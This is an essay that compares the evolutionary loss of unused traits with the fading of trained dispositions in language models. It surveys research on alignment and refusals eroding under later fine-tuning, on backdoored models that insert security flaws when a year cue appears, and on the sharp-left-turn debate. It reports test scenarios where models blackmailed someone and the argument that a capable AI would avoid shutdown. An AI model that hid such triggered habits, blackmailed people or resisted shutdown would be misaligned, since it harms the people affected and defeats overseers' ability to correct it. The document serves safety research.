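Training penalised the network for producing deleted pairs, because they never came next in the new data. It neither rewarded nor penalised reading them, because the network's input never contained any. Reading them was therefore an unrewarded disposition in the strict sense, and the network still eventually lost that ability.

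Luo and colleagues suspected that random variation between minibatches had erased it, and tested this by changing the learning rate. If the learning rate triples, a steady push should cause the same change in a third of the steps. Noise should take a ninth of the steps, because random steps add up only as the square root of their number. Across three learning rates, the loss of deleted pairs from the output sped up as expected from a steady push, and the loss of the ability to read them sped up as expected from noise.

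They also changed the loss so that it stopped pushing down a symbol's score once it was 8 points below the highest, which makes the symbol about 3,000 times less likely than the top-scoring one. The share of deleted pairs in the output then levelled off at a small value, but the internal representations decayed on the same schedule as before, so continued pressure against the deleted pairs did not cause the decay.

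Weight decay sped up the loss of the representations when its timescale, 1/(ηλ), was shorter than that of the noise. Pulling every weight back towards its pretrained value slowed the loss, and a strong enough pull preserved the representations for the whole run. Neither rule changed how quickly the deleted pairs disappeared from the output.

To find out how much the network had kept, Luo and colleagues retrained it on the full grammar from different points in the fine-tuning. When they started after the deleted pairs had left the output but before the representations decayed, the network recovered most of the pairs much faster than an untrained network learned them, except those from the last round of the grammar, which an untrained network learns within very few steps. From the latest starting point, the network was faster than an untrained one only on pairs from the first round, and slower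 on the rest. Recovery began to slow with later starting points even while the representations were intact, because the fine-tuning kept making the deleted pairs less probable.

An experiment with ordinary language gave a similar result. Researchers trained an eight-layer model on a random mix of English and French passages, then on English alone. The model stopped producing French well before step 100, but its internal handling of French, which they measured by comparing sentences with scrambled versions, began to degrade only after about step 100. The model recovered French immediately if French text returned before that point, but relearned it much less readily afterwards. A model trained on English and Turkish behaved the same way.

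A hundred steps is short for fine-tuning, so in practice a lost behaviour may be easy to recover only briefly. In two released programming models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, the separation appeared only in some cases.

### Old abilities behind a small change

Earlier work had shown that an ability can be hidden but had not followed one until it was lost. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, concluded that fine-tuning rarely alters what a network learned in pretraining and usually adds a small transformation on top, which they call a wrapper.

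In one experiment, researchers took a network that could count how often certain letters occur in a string and fine-tuned it to count a different letter, using strings in which the two counts often differed by a fixed amount. If the strings always have two more b's than a's, for example, the network can count the a's and add 2. Removing a few weights or neurons was often enough to bring back the original count, and a few steps of training on the original task had the same effect. The researchers saw similar results in language models trained on simple children's stories.

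In this example, the new training in effect still rewarded the old ability, because a network that counts the a's and adds 2 still needs to count the a's. The new training would therefore preserve that part of the ability, much as selection preserves a gene that has a second function. Where the new task has no use for an old ability, the results of Luo and colleagues suggest that the ability stays recoverable only until noise or weight decay erodes it.

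*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the same kind of recovery for safe behaviour. After later fine-tuning had weakened that behaviour, a second round of training on alignment data restored it substantially faster than the first round had taught it. A model can therefore behave almost as if the original training had never happened, while its weights still make relearning easier.

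### When a cheaper method takes over

A network can also lose an ability when training data are removed and not replaced. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add two whole numbers between 0 and 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. A network trained on only some of the 12,769 possible sums often memorises those answers first and gets the others wrong. Much later, it can switch to a general method and get them all right, a change researchers call grokking.

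Varma and colleagues explain the switch by the size of the weights each method needs. A network that memorises has to store every answer, so it needs larger weights as the training set grows, while the general method needs the same weights however many sums there are. Suppose that memorising adds 1 unit to the weight penalty for each sum and the general method adds 1,000 units in total. Memorising has the smaller penalty with 500 sums, but with 5,000 the general method does, and weight decay gradually moves the network towards it.

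They therefore predicted that a network would abandon the general method if its training set shrank enough, and called this ungrokking. To test it, they trained networks on the full dataset until the networks had mastered the task, then continued training on a subset. When the subset was large, the networks still got the omitted sums right. Below a critical size, their accuracy on those sums fell to nearly zero. The critical size for this task was somewhat under 1,500 sums, or less than about 12 percent of the total. Several other tasks showed the same sharp transition.

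The general method still gave the right answer to every remaining sum in the training data, so training never penalised its answers. The network dropped it because it was no longer the most efficient way to get those answers. This resembles selection against an organ that takes resources to maintain but is no longer useful. The difference is that the network replaced the general method with another way of doing the same job, while a cavefish can lose its eyes without replacing them.

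The strength of weight decay did not affect the final accuracy. The theory predicts this, because a stronger penalty applies to both methods and still favours the one that needs smaller weights. In a finite population, by contrast, drift can override selection against a trait if its disadvantage is small enough. Weaker decay slows grokking, so it would probably slow ungrokking too.

Networks sometimes grok without weight decay, so weight decay cannot be the whole explanation. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent has another bias that works in the same direction. They also expect language models to behave less simply, because these models combine many circuits that differ in efficiency rather than using one of two.

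A network can also stop using a method while the training data stay the same. In-context learning is the use of information in the prompt, such as a few worked examples, without any change to the weights. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained networks on artificial data where the right answer could be found either from the prompt or from information stored in the weights. In-context learning emerged first, then disappeared as the networks came to rely on their weights, and the training loss fell throughout. This happened across a range of model sizes and datasets.

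In-context learning was still useful when a competing strategy displaced it, since answers worked out from the prompt still lowered the loss. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), by some of the same researchers, found that the competitor is a hybrid that uses both the weights and the prompt. It shares parts of the network with in-context learning, so the two strategies help each other develop before the competitor replaces in-context learning.

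Varma and colleagues report that in Singh and colleagues' experiments, in-context learning faded without weight decay but stayed strong with it. Weight decay helped to preserve a general ability here, whereas in ungrokking it helped to remove one. Both results fit the idea that weight decay favours whichever method needs smaller weights, which is usually the general method when there is plenty of training data and memorisation when there is very little.

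### Alignment training followed by other training

For large language models, the closest test of an unrewarded disposition is OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026. The researchers started with a model about the size of o4-mini. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents, most of them fictional, in which AI systems behave well, and another on the same number in which AI systems behave badly. They trained a third copy on neither set. They then trained all three on mathematics, programming and reasoning questions, with no safety training, so this stage neither reinforced nor directly penalised what the documents had taught.

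Afterwards, the documents made a consistent difference only on tests that resembled them. On multiple-choice questions about similar stories, the copy trained on documents about good behaviour did best and the copy trained on documents about bad behaviour did worst. Those two copies scored about the same on five of seven tests of chat behaviour, and the copy trained on documents about bad behaviour did better on one of the other two. On tests where the model takes actions, such as programming tasks that give it an opportunity to cheat, the three copies had similar average scores.

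The later training may have erased what the documents taught, or the lessons may never have carried over to situations unlike the stories. OpenAI's researchers saw signs of both. Scores on six of the seven chat tests also improved during the reinforcement learning, even though no reward targeted safety, and this improvement was larger than the effect of the documents.

De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, found that supervised training on unrelated examples can also undo alignment. They took two versions of the open model Qwen3-32B that other researchers had trained to answer in the spirit of a philosophy of impermanence. That training had made the model less likely to commit murder or smuggle out data in fictional scenarios. One version was trained only on example answers, while the other was first trained on documents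 about the philosophy. De la Fuente and Conmy then trained both on general questions and answers unrelated to the philosophy.

At its worst point, the version without the documents had lost 88 percent of its improvement, and the version with them had lost 39 percent. For example, if the first training had cut the rate of misbehaviour from 50 to 10 percent, these losses would raise it to about 45 and 26 percent respectively. Scores on a test of graduate-level science recovered during the same training, so the model was losing one trained behaviour while regaining an ability. Each result comes from a single training run, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

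None of the new examples penalised the philosophy directly. But Qwen3-32B had written the answers itself, so training on them may have pulled the model back towards its original habits in general. The order of training also mattered. When de la Fuente and Conmy mixed such examples into the alignment training from the start, so that the model saw them alongside examples of the new behaviour, it kept both the behaviour and its science scores. When they added the examples only afterwards, the behaviour weakened.

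Smaller networks also depend on continued training. In *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), simple networks first learned from people to follow rules of conduct, then moved to an environment that rewarded only completing the task. With a learning rate of 0.05, networks that trained only on their latest experience went from breaking the rules less than 0.7 percent of the time to 99.9 percent. Across four learning rates, these networks broke the rules more than 99 percent of the time after five encounters with each situation. Networks that kept retraining on everything they had seen broke the rules at most 0.01 percent of the time.

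Every network without this replay ended up breaking the rules. If following and breaking the rules had earned equal rewards, chance should have left some networks following them. Breaking them must therefore have earned more reward, so the environment penalised following the rules even though nobody had set a penalty for it.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found that alignment can survive long reinforcement learning. They trained models at Anthropic on documents about the principles the company wants its Claude models to follow, and on stories about AI systems that behave well. In one experiment, this training cut the rate at which a model blackmailed someone in a test scenario from 65 to 19 percent. In another, models trained on such documents kept their advantage through reinforcement learning and continued to improve.

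However, that reinforcement learning used tasks aimed at harmlessness, so it still rewarded the behaviour. The result shows that the two methods work well together, but not that the effects of the first would last without the second. In a separate report on using AI agents to correct alignment failures, Anthropic states that it did not test whether the gains persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

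### Refusals after harmless fine-tuning

A model's habit of refusing dangerous requests can weaken very quickly. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues pointed this out in 2023, and Springer and colleagues review several related findings. In one, Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo were trained on ordinary instructions for fewer than 100 steps, and their refusals of adversarial requests dropped sharply within the first five. In others, refusals remained stable for several steps and then dropped quickly. Both patterns are evidence against a slow, even decline.

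*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) tests whether the loss depends on which harmless examples the model is fine-tuned on. The researchers picked examples whose gradients conflicted least with the model's safety training, which should have limited the damage. This reduced the harm, but the model still complied with more than 52 percent of the harmful requests in a benchmark. The researchers concluded that general movement of the weights during fine-tuning is enough to disrupt refusals.

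Refusals probably weaken because harmless training examples penalise them indirectly. These examples contain no dangerous requests, so they never show that refusing one is wrong. But the model complies in nearly all of them, and each one makes compliance slightly more probable and refusal slightly less probable, perhaps for every kind of request. The accumulated noise that eroded the grammar network's representations is too slow to be the cause. It took orders of magnitude longer than the change in that network's output, while refusals can weaken within a few steps.

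Some safety behaviours are less fragile. *Alignment Inertia* (2026) calls alignment "selectively sticky" because some of a model's decisions hold even when a legitimate operator instructs it otherwise. Further fine-tuning did not reliably make these decisions easier to change, and sometimes made them harder to change. The effect depended on the subject and on the direction of the change, so the amount of later training alone doesn't predict which behaviours survive.

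### Training that opposes a behaviour

We expect a behaviour to fade faster if later training directly opposes it, but how broad the behaviour is can also matter. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI trained a model with reinforcement learning in which 5 percent of the data rewarded traits such as honesty, caution and openness to correction. They then fine-tuned both this model and a version from before any reinforcement learning to give bad medical advice. The table shows how far each model's scores fell. Higher scores are better.

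| Test | Fall without reinforcement learning | Fall after reinforcement learning on beneficial traits |
|---|---|---|
| Medical answers (HealthBench) | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Medical answers (HealthBench Professional) | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about the model's values and goals | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's rules for its models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The fine-tuning penalised good medical advice, and both models got worse at it. On the other three tests, which cover behaviour that the new examples did not address, the model with beneficial-trait training lost much less than the other model. The fine-tuning damaged those behaviours through their connection to medical advice, so this is a case of interference.

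The comparison cannot show that the beneficial traits provided the protection, because the two models differed in all of their reinforcement learning, not just in the 5 percent. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that any large amount of reinforcement learning might make some aligned behaviour harder to dislodge. A fairer baseline would have had the same amount of reinforcement learning without the rewards for those traits. They used such a baseline in most of their other experiments.

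### Behaviours that wait for a cue

Some dispositions appear only when the prompt contains a particular cue. Training that never includes the cue can't act on them directly, just as selection can't act on a squirrel's response to snakes where there are no snakes. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training largely failed to remove this behaviour, and it persisted most in the largest models.

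Safety training without the cue neither rewards nor penalises such a habit. The grammar experiments suggest that the habit would still disappear eventually, because noise would change the weights it shares with other behaviour.

The cue can also be a whole type of situation. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarises a 2025 result by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning meant to correct misaligned models worked only in situations that resemble a chat. A model corrected this way may therefore behave well in conversation but still misbehave when it runs programs or uses tools.

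*Backdoor4Good* (2026) describes models that switch to a useful behaviour when a cue appears. Later training on general instructions, similar to the material the models had learned from, often left these behaviours intact. After training on programming, which was less similar, the cue triggered some of the behaviours less often, but the models did not start to behave erratically.

*Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) found the opposite effect of similarity. A fingerprint is a set of secret questions with unusual answers that lets a model's owner recognise copies of it. Further training on general instructions erased more fingerprints as the number of examples grew, roughly in proportion to its logarithm, so going from 1,000 to 10,000 examples would erase about as many as going from 10,000 to 100,000. Training on mathematics erased fewer fingerprints than training on general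 instructions, even with a dataset four times as large. The researchers suggest that mathematical questions interfere less with the fingerprint questions because they are less similar to them.

Both findings could be right. Training on similar data can overwrite a behaviour by teaching different answers to related questions, or preserve it by continuing to use the parts of the network it depends on. The studies used different behaviours and amounts of training, so they don't show which effect is usually stronger.

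### Model size and the return to pretraining

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) offers a general reason why fine-tuned behaviours fade. A model that predicts a text well can also compress it into fewer bits, so the researchers used compression to measure how well a model fits each dataset it has learned from. They found that when further training disturbs the model, its fit to each dataset changes in inverse relation to the dataset's size. If the change is exactly inversely proportional to size and the pretraining text is a thousand times larger than the alignment data, the fit to the alignment data changes a thousand times as much. The model therefore loses its alignment while keeping its pretraining behaviour.

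The researchers call this elasticity, though the pattern doesn't require anything like a spring pulling the model back. Alignment training changes the weights much less than pretraining does, so a disturbance of a given size could undo more of alignment's effect than of pretraining's. Because of the expense, the researchers haven't tracked elasticity through a full cycle of pretraining and alignment.

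According to *Alignment midtraining for animals*, further fine-tuning quickly erases earlier fine-tuning, while behaviour from pretraining is far more robust. The smaller losses in the version of Qwen3-32B trained on documents about its philosophy fit this, since training on documents resembles pretraining. The OpenAI experiment is harder to reconcile with it. Those models were also trained on documents, totalling 340 million tokens, yet little of the effect remained on most tests. The documents were stories about AI systems in general, which may affect a model less than an explanation of how it should behave itself.

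Elasticity grew stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data. That fits *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025), which found that larger models forget less of what they already know when they learn to follow instructions. In Hubinger and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the largest models were the best at keeping a habit learned in fine-tuning. *CapTrack* (2026) found no consistent relation between size and forgetting across most abilities. The clearest exception was citing sources, where smaller models lost more.

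## Where does the analogy between evolution and training fail?

Biologists cannot turn off mutation, but developers can turn off weight decay, and a weight with zero gradient then keeps its value however long training lasts. After release, a model's weights usually stay fixed, so disuse alone can't erode a disposition. The closest parallel in biology is the frozen ancestral bacteria that Lenski's group keeps.

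"Use it or lose it" is therefore a good long-run prediction for genes but not for networks in general. Mutations fall on all of a fish's genes at roughly the same rate, so biologists can estimate when a population moved underground by counting its broken vision genes. Two networks could train for the same number of steps without any reward for a disposition, and one might keep it while the other lost it. The outcome depends on the developers' settings and on how much the network uses the same weights for the new data, so nobody could work out when the reward stopped without knowing both.

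The damage from weight decay is also easier to undo than that of a broken gene, which has no similarly simple repair. If decay reduces two weights from 0.4 and −0.2 to 0.2 and −0.1, their ratio stays the same, and doubling both restores them exactly.

### What an unused trait costs

A small cavefish uses up to 15 percent less energy at rest because it has lost its eyes and the part of the brain that serves them. Biologists expect selection to act fastest against the traits that use the most energy, but this doesn't apply to a network, which does the same arithmetic whether or not it has a particular disposition. If weight decay acts alone, it most weakens the dispositions that need large weights, however little computation they involve.

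In a small population, selection against a slightly harmful trait can also be too weak to overcome genetic drift. Weight decay has no such threshold, and a lower setting only slows the removal of unrewarded dispositions.

### Blind mutation and directed steps

Mutations arise without regard to their effects, and selection then sorts them, whereas a gradient step already points towards a lower loss on the current examples. Training can therefore remove some dispositions much faster than one would expect from biology. Fine-tuning on harmless examples can weaken a model's refusals within five steps, because the steps move shared weights in a consistent direction. Neutral mutations don't change a gene in a consistent direction, so they can't weaken it in this way.

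Networks can also recover a lost behaviour faster than lineages recover a lost trait. Dollo's law rests on how unlikely it is that many blind changes will be undone, so it hardly applies to a network whose training data again include the lost behaviour. For example, the model that Luo and colleagues trained recovered French at once when French text returned early enough.

Gradient descent gets its direction entirely from the training examples, however. The gradient on a set of English programming tasks contains no information about whether French replies matter. In that respect gradient descent is as undirected as mutation, and its steps are larger and better coordinated.

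Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe a related difference in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Natural selection had to build the human brain through a genome of 3 billion bases, about 750 megabytes, and could add only a few bits of information per generation. They think this favoured compact solutions, and that making people sincerely friendly took simpler genes than encoding a complete guide to faking friendliness. Gradient descent adjusts billions of weights directly and has room for many narrow patterns.

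If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the difference matters for how long dispositions last. A general disposition survives as long as training rewards it in some situations, just as cave animals keep a gene that has a second function. A collection of narrow habits can produce the same behavior, but each habit could disappear separately once its own situation dropped out of the training data. Yudkowsky and Soares don't draw this conclusion, and nobody has measured how general most trained dispositions are.

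### One model instead of a population

Père David's deer still groom themselves for ticks, possibly because they have too little genetic variation to lose the behavior. A lack of variation can't protect a disposition in a neural network, because gradient descent doesn't need competing variants and can change any weight with a nonzero gradient.

A population can also keep working copies of a gene after other copies have broken, and immigrants can bring in more. Immigrant river fish brought working eyes back to Caballo Moro cave. A model has only one value for each weight, and a training step overwrites it. The old value survives only if the developers saved an earlier copy of the model.

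Developers sometimes train several versions of a model and release the one that tests best. This choice can preserve a disposition that no training step rewards. If testers reject every version that has stopped refusing dangerous requests, their choice acts like purifying selection on whole models. This works only if at least one version still refuses them and the tests can detect the difference.

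### Generations and steps

Generations can't be converted directly into training steps, but the two can be roughly compared by counting half-lives. In the table, genes lose function at the neutral rate and weights shrink through weight decay alone. For the golden mole, the number of disabling mutations per gene gives the number of elapsed half-lives, so its generation time isn't needed.

| Case | Time without use | Half-lives elapsed |
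|---|---|---|
| Vision genes of the Mexican tetra | 175,000 generations | 0.2 |
| Vision genes of *Lucifuga dentata* | 370,000 generations | 0.4 |
| Lens and cornea genes of the Cape golden mole | about 26 million years | 9 |
| Fine-tuning a model on a new language | 1,000 steps | 0.003 |
| Fine-tuning with η = 0.0001 and λ = 0.01 | 10,000 steps | 0.014 |
| Original training of OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.22 million steps | 38 |

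The 10,000-step run is equivalent to about 13,000 generations in a cave, enough for a fish with 85 useless vision genes to lose about one. On the same scale, a full pretraining run lasts longer than golden moles have lived underground. Interference, the main threat during fine-tuning, has no fixed half-life, because the same number of steps may do a great deal of damage or none, depending on the new examples.

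### Restoring the reward

Light returned to the Caballo Moro cave only because its roof collapsed by chance, whereas developers can bring back a reward whenever they like, or never remove it. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a post on an AI forum, argues that training is more like dog breeding than natural selection because breeders and developers both choose what to reward and in which surroundings. The post also suggests that AI labs may already alternate training on checkable tasks with training on a model's character, because training on the tasks can harm the character.

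Continued retraining preserved rule-following in small networks, but a developer's reward covers only what a grader measures. A river restores selection on every trait that affects survival there, including traits that no biologist has thought to study. A developer has to know that a disposition exists before protecting it, and a habit that appears only on a rare cue may go unnoticed until someone needs it. Rewards can also conflict, in which case restoring one weakens what the other maintains. According to the breeding post, for example, training a model to please its users can undermine training it to guide a deluded user back to reality.

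### Small mutations add up to gradient descent

Despite these differences, mutation and selection can produce the same average change as gradient descent. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) proved this for a simple case in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*. They add a small random number to every weight of a network, drawn from a normal distribution with variance σ². If the loss doesn't rise, they keep the mutated network. If it rises by ΔU, they keep the mutated network with probability e^(−βΔU) and otherwise restore the old weights. A larger β makes selection stricter.

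A single weight with slope g shows why this works. Mutations raise and lower the weight equally often. Those that reduce the loss all survive, while a small harmful mutation of size ε survives with a probability of about 1 − βgε. The missing harmful mutations leave an average change of

−(βσ²/2) × g

This is gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2. If β = 100 and σ = 0.001, the learning rate is 0.00005, and a slope of 2 lowers the weight by an average of 0.0001 per mutation. A single mutation typically moves the weight ten times as far in either direction, so a run looks random until the accumulated average change is as large as the accumulated random variation, after about 100 mutations.

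The strictness β corresponds to population size. In Kimura's formula, a mutation with advantage s is e^(4Ns) times as likely to fix as one with an equal disadvantage. The matching ratio here is e^(βΔU), with β in place of 4N. When β is low, more harmful mutations fix, as happens through drift in a small population.

Whitelam and colleagues tested the result on two networks learning to draw a sine wave, one with 90 weights and a deeper one with 7,489. They kept only mutants that did not raise the loss. Under that rule, the average change has nearly the same length whether the slope is steep or shallow. Gradient descent with its steps rescaled in the same way gave weights that matched the average of 1,000 runs of the small network and 100 of the large one. In another test, with a finite β, single runs looked little like gradient descent, but their average followed it.

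The proof is exact only in the limit of vanishingly small mutations, and it covers one network at a time. Evolutionary methods in which networks exchange material or change their structure do not reduce to simple gradient descent.

The analogy also fails for behaviours that fitness ignores. If a weight has no effect on the loss, its average change is zero under both rules, so the formula still holds. But plain gradient descent leaves the weight exactly where it was, while each surviving mutation moves it at random. With σ = 0.001, and if nearly all mutations survive, the weight ends up about 0.1 from its starting value after 10,000 mutations. A weight that started at 0.05 would still average 0.05 over many runs, but in most runs it would end up far from that value, and a behaviour that depended on it would be lost in nearly every run.

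The contrast is complete in the long run, when the mutation process with a finite β visits each possible network with a probability proportional to e^(−βU), where U is the network's loss. This distribution favours no value of an ignored weight over any other, so no trace of the weight's original value remains. Ordinary training lies somewhere in between, because minibatch noise moves the weights that the examples use and leaves the rest unchanged.

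### The Price equation

The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank (2025) brings many more learning rules into one scheme in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*. He starts from an equation that George Price published in 1970, which splits the change in a population's average trait into a part due to some individuals leaving more offspring than others and a part due to offspring differing from their parents.

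Suppose half the fish in a cave have 3-millimetre eyes and half have 2-millimetre eyes, and small-eyed fish leave 11 young for every 9 that large-eyed fish leave. If the young have exactly their parents' eye size, the average falls from 2.5 to 2.45 millimetres in one generation. If mutation also makes the young's eyes 0.01 millimetres smaller on average, the total fall is 0.06 millimetres. When selection stops, only the 0.01-millimetre fall from mutation remains, which is the slow dwindling that Darwin guessed at in 1872.

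Frank rewrites this, with a term for noise, as

change = M × f + b + ξ

Here f is the force, the slope of performance against the trait. M is the metric, which sets how far a given force moves the trait. The bias b is any steady change that doesn't come from the force, and ξ is random noise. In the cave, M is the variance in eye size, 0.25, and f is −0.2 per millimetre, so their product is −0.05. In plain gradient descent, M is the learning rate, f is the downhill slope of the loss, b includes weight decay and ξ is the noise from minibatches.

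Relaxed selection then means the same thing in both settings. The force on a trait falls to zero, and what happens to the trait depends on the bias, the noise and any force on other traits. In a population, M also contains the covariances between traits, so selection on a useful trait also changes a useless one that varies with it. Plain gradient descent has no such terms linking one weight to another, but each weight affects many behaviours, so training one behaviour can similarly change others.

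The scheme organises the comparison but does not predict which term is largest, and Frank describes the law as a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis. His treatment of weight decay shows how much the classification depends on convention. He counts it as bias, which makes it analogous to a steady mutational trend. Under plain gradient descent, one could equally treat it as a penalty on squared weights, which makes it analogous to the energy an eye uses.

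Under this scheme, the quantities to measure are the bias and the noise that remain once the force is gone. A large bias means predictable loss at a known rate, while large noise means loss that varies from run to run.

### The "sharp left turn"

AI researchers' arguments about evolution have mostly concerned a different prediction. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares expects that an AI system will at some point become capable far outside the situations it was trained in, while its good behaviour fails to carry over. He calls this a sharp left turn. His evidence is that natural selection favoured human ancestors who had many descendants, yet people invented condoms once they could reason about reproduction.

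He imagines developers who have trained a system to let its operators remove it from a game and to avoid strip-mining in *Minecraft*. He thinks such dispositions would get "steamrolled", because many kinds of training teach the same lessons about thinking effectively, but nothing pulls a system's goals towards its developers' goals as strongly. A system that is good at pursuing almost any goal would have a reason to avoid shutdown.

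This claim is about a reversal of selection, not decay through disuse. The human example is also poor evidence that dispositions disappear. People still enjoy sweet food, and they still enjoy sex long after contraception broke much of its link with reproduction. These appetites lasted, but their effects changed in new surroundings. If AI systems followed that pattern, their trained dispositions would remain but no longer produce the results developers wanted.

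Soares's prediction is hard to test in advance. He does not count a model's good answers to moral questions as evidence against it. He also concedes that most of the early evidence he expects has already appeared, so sceptics may remain unconvinced until it is too late.

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that human capabilities grew rapidly for a reason that has no counterpart in AI training. He estimates that a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, nearly all of which were lost at death before culture let people pass on some of their learning. Even if people passed on only one part in 10,000, it would accumulate about 100,000 times faster than genetic change. Developers don't use most of their computing power to train learners that they then delete, so he sees no similar untapped source of rapid progress in AI.

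Pope expects trained dispositions to survive mostly intact as models gain new capabilities, with some interference that ordinary engineering can fix. He thinks a model's values come mainly from its data, and that changing the optimiser or architecture affects them little. He also argues that, although internet text is enormously varied, little of it can interfere badly with alignment methods, because those methods work on current models.

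That last argument is weaker than it looks, since developers usually apply alignment training after training on internet text. Other training that comes after alignment training can severely damage its effects. In one of two versions, training on unrelated questions erased up to 88 percent of Qwen3-32B's improvement.

In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) objects that explaining one event in human history doesn't make evolution useless as evidence about anything else. If we rejected every comparison that involved a known mechanism absent from AI, he argues, we would have to discard most arguments from past cases. The objection is fair, but it shows only that evolution could be evidence. Whether gene decay predicts anything about dispositions still depends on whether genes and dispositions are lost through similar mechanisms.

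Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), he compares the genome to the code that developers write, and learning within a lifetime to training. On that view, the closest biological evidence about an unrewarded disposition would come from habits and skills that a person stops practising, rather than from cavefish. The objection applies most strongly to predictions about what goals an AI system will have. It applies less to the narrower comparison with gene decay, because genes and weights are both stored settings that feedback used to maintain, regardless of what they produce.

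In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), Byrnes replaces evolution with an imaginary designer, Ev, who gave humans their innate drives 100,000 years ago and then left them alone. If she returned today, she would find the same drives in a world with ice cream and video games, and some people taking medicine to suppress the hunger she designed. Similarly, a system that keeps learning without supervision might keep a disposition and find ways around it. Byrnes thinks close supervision could change the outcome, but he leaves open whether good motives would persist in a system that develops new ideas by itself.

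*A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* (2025) reframes the dispute as a question about slack, the room a learner has before feedback corrects it. Evolution allowed a lot of slack, because a lifetime of learning produced little feedback beyond a count of offspring. This version fits the evidence on trained dispositions better than either side's original, since experimenters can vary the gap between rewards.

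### Biological predictions that researchers could test

In cave animals, a gene with several functions outlasts a specialised one. In a neural network, sharing weights with other behaviours protects a disposition from weight decay but exposes it to interference from later training. Researchers could test this by training two dispositions to equal strength in a small model, one using the same weights as later training and the other using mostly separate weights, and checking the overlap by removing neurons. The separate disposition should last longer in a short run with a high learning rate, and the shared one should last longer in a run several times longer than 1/(ηλ) steps, the timescale of weight decay. If the shared disposition lasted longer even in short runs, shared use would protect dispositions more than the theory of interference allows.

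Occasional use should also preserve a disposition, though probably without a steep threshold. Later need can't bring back a gene once a population has lost its last working copy, whereas each use in a network can repair some of the damage. As a simple model, let a disposition lose strength with half-life H, and let each use, once every T steps, restore a fraction r of what is missing. Its strength just after each use then settles at

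r / (1 − (1 − r) × 2^(−T/H))

With r = 0.1, that is 94 percent of full strength when T is a hundredth of the half-life, 62 percent when T is a tenth of it, and 18 percent when the two are equal. Researchers could test whether retention falls this gradually by including the relevant examples in one batch out of every T. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* proposes a related experiment that trains one agent with frequent feedback and another with sparse feedback, then compares how well their alignment carries over to a new situation.

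Blind cavefish can have sighted hybrid offspring when the parents lost sight through different genes, which suggests a third test. Researchers could make ten copies of a model, fine-tune each separately until all had lost a disposition, and average their weights. If the losses came from independent random changes to the weights, averaging would cut the squared error in each weight about tenfold and might bring the disposition back. If training pushed every copy the same way, the averaged model would lack it too. Averaging only works if the copies stay close to one another, so the researchers would also need to check that the averaged model still performs the new task.

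Finally, selection can't favour useful traits over harmful ones if neither ever appears. Suppose one model has a hidden habit of inserting security flaws when it sees a cue, and a matched model has a harmless habit triggered by a cue. If later training never includes the cue and both habits use similar weights, the two habits should last about equally long. Experimenters could test this by training such pairs and varying the learning rate and weight decay. If the harmful habit consistently disappeared first, the later training would be indirectly penalising it. If both lasted equally long, ordinary training would offer no special protection against hidden harmful habits.
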